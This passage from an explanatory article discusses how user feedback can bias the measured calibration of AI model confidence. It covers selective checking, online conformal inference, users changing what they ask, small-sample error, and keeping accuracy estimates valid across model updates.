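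If the provider instead treats silence as success, it overestimates the model's accuracy. If a user notices only half of the mistakes, a model with 80% accuracy appears to have 90%. Similarly, adaptive conformal inference would hold the *reported* miss rate at 10% while the true rate was 20%. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't reveal either problem.

People also tend to check the answers they doubt. A user who checks only answers with less than 70% confidence provides no evidence about those marked 95%, where an unnoticed error could do the most damage. The best remedy is to grade a random sample of answers at every confidence level. This requires a reliable source of correct answers, such as an expert, and the user's permission to read conversations that may be private.

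The theory mostly does not address this problem. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) acknowledges that whether feedback is available in its example applications still needs to be checked. Gibbs and Candès, and Jun and Ohn, ran their tests on data in which every true outcome became known. Hedna and colleagues tested language models on a stream of changing questions, but their method used the models' judgements of their own answers instead of feedback from users.

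### When the user or the model changes

Feedback can change what a user asks. If a model fails on a user's legal questions, the user may stop asking them. The model's average accuracy for that user then rises, although the model is no better at law, and the higher average would mislead the user if they asked legal questions again. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, argues that calibration is a property of the forecasts and outcomes together, so a claim about it should specify what stays fixed, such as the model, the user's behaviour and the way of checking answers.

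A change of subject also makes old grades less relevant. Using only recent grades helps the system adapt but gives it less data. With 20 independent grades at 90% accuracy, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the system can easily mistake random variation for a change of subject. Keeping a separate record for each subject avoids mixing them but leaves even fewer grades for each one.

Updates to the model cause a similar problem. A user who grades five answers a week at one confidence level takes 17 weeks to grade 85. If the provider replaces the model every three months, the evidence is out of date before the user has collected enough. Sequential guarantees still apply to the combined stream of answers from the old and new models, since they allow for any change, but the corrections may be wrong for a long time after each update.

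A provider could partly solve this with the idea behind RetroAdj, by storing the user's past questions with their verified answers, running the new model on them and recalculating its accuracy at each confidence level. This would work well for factual questions whose answers haven't changed. It would be harder for long conversations, because the new model might reply differently from the old one, and the user's next message would then no longer fit.
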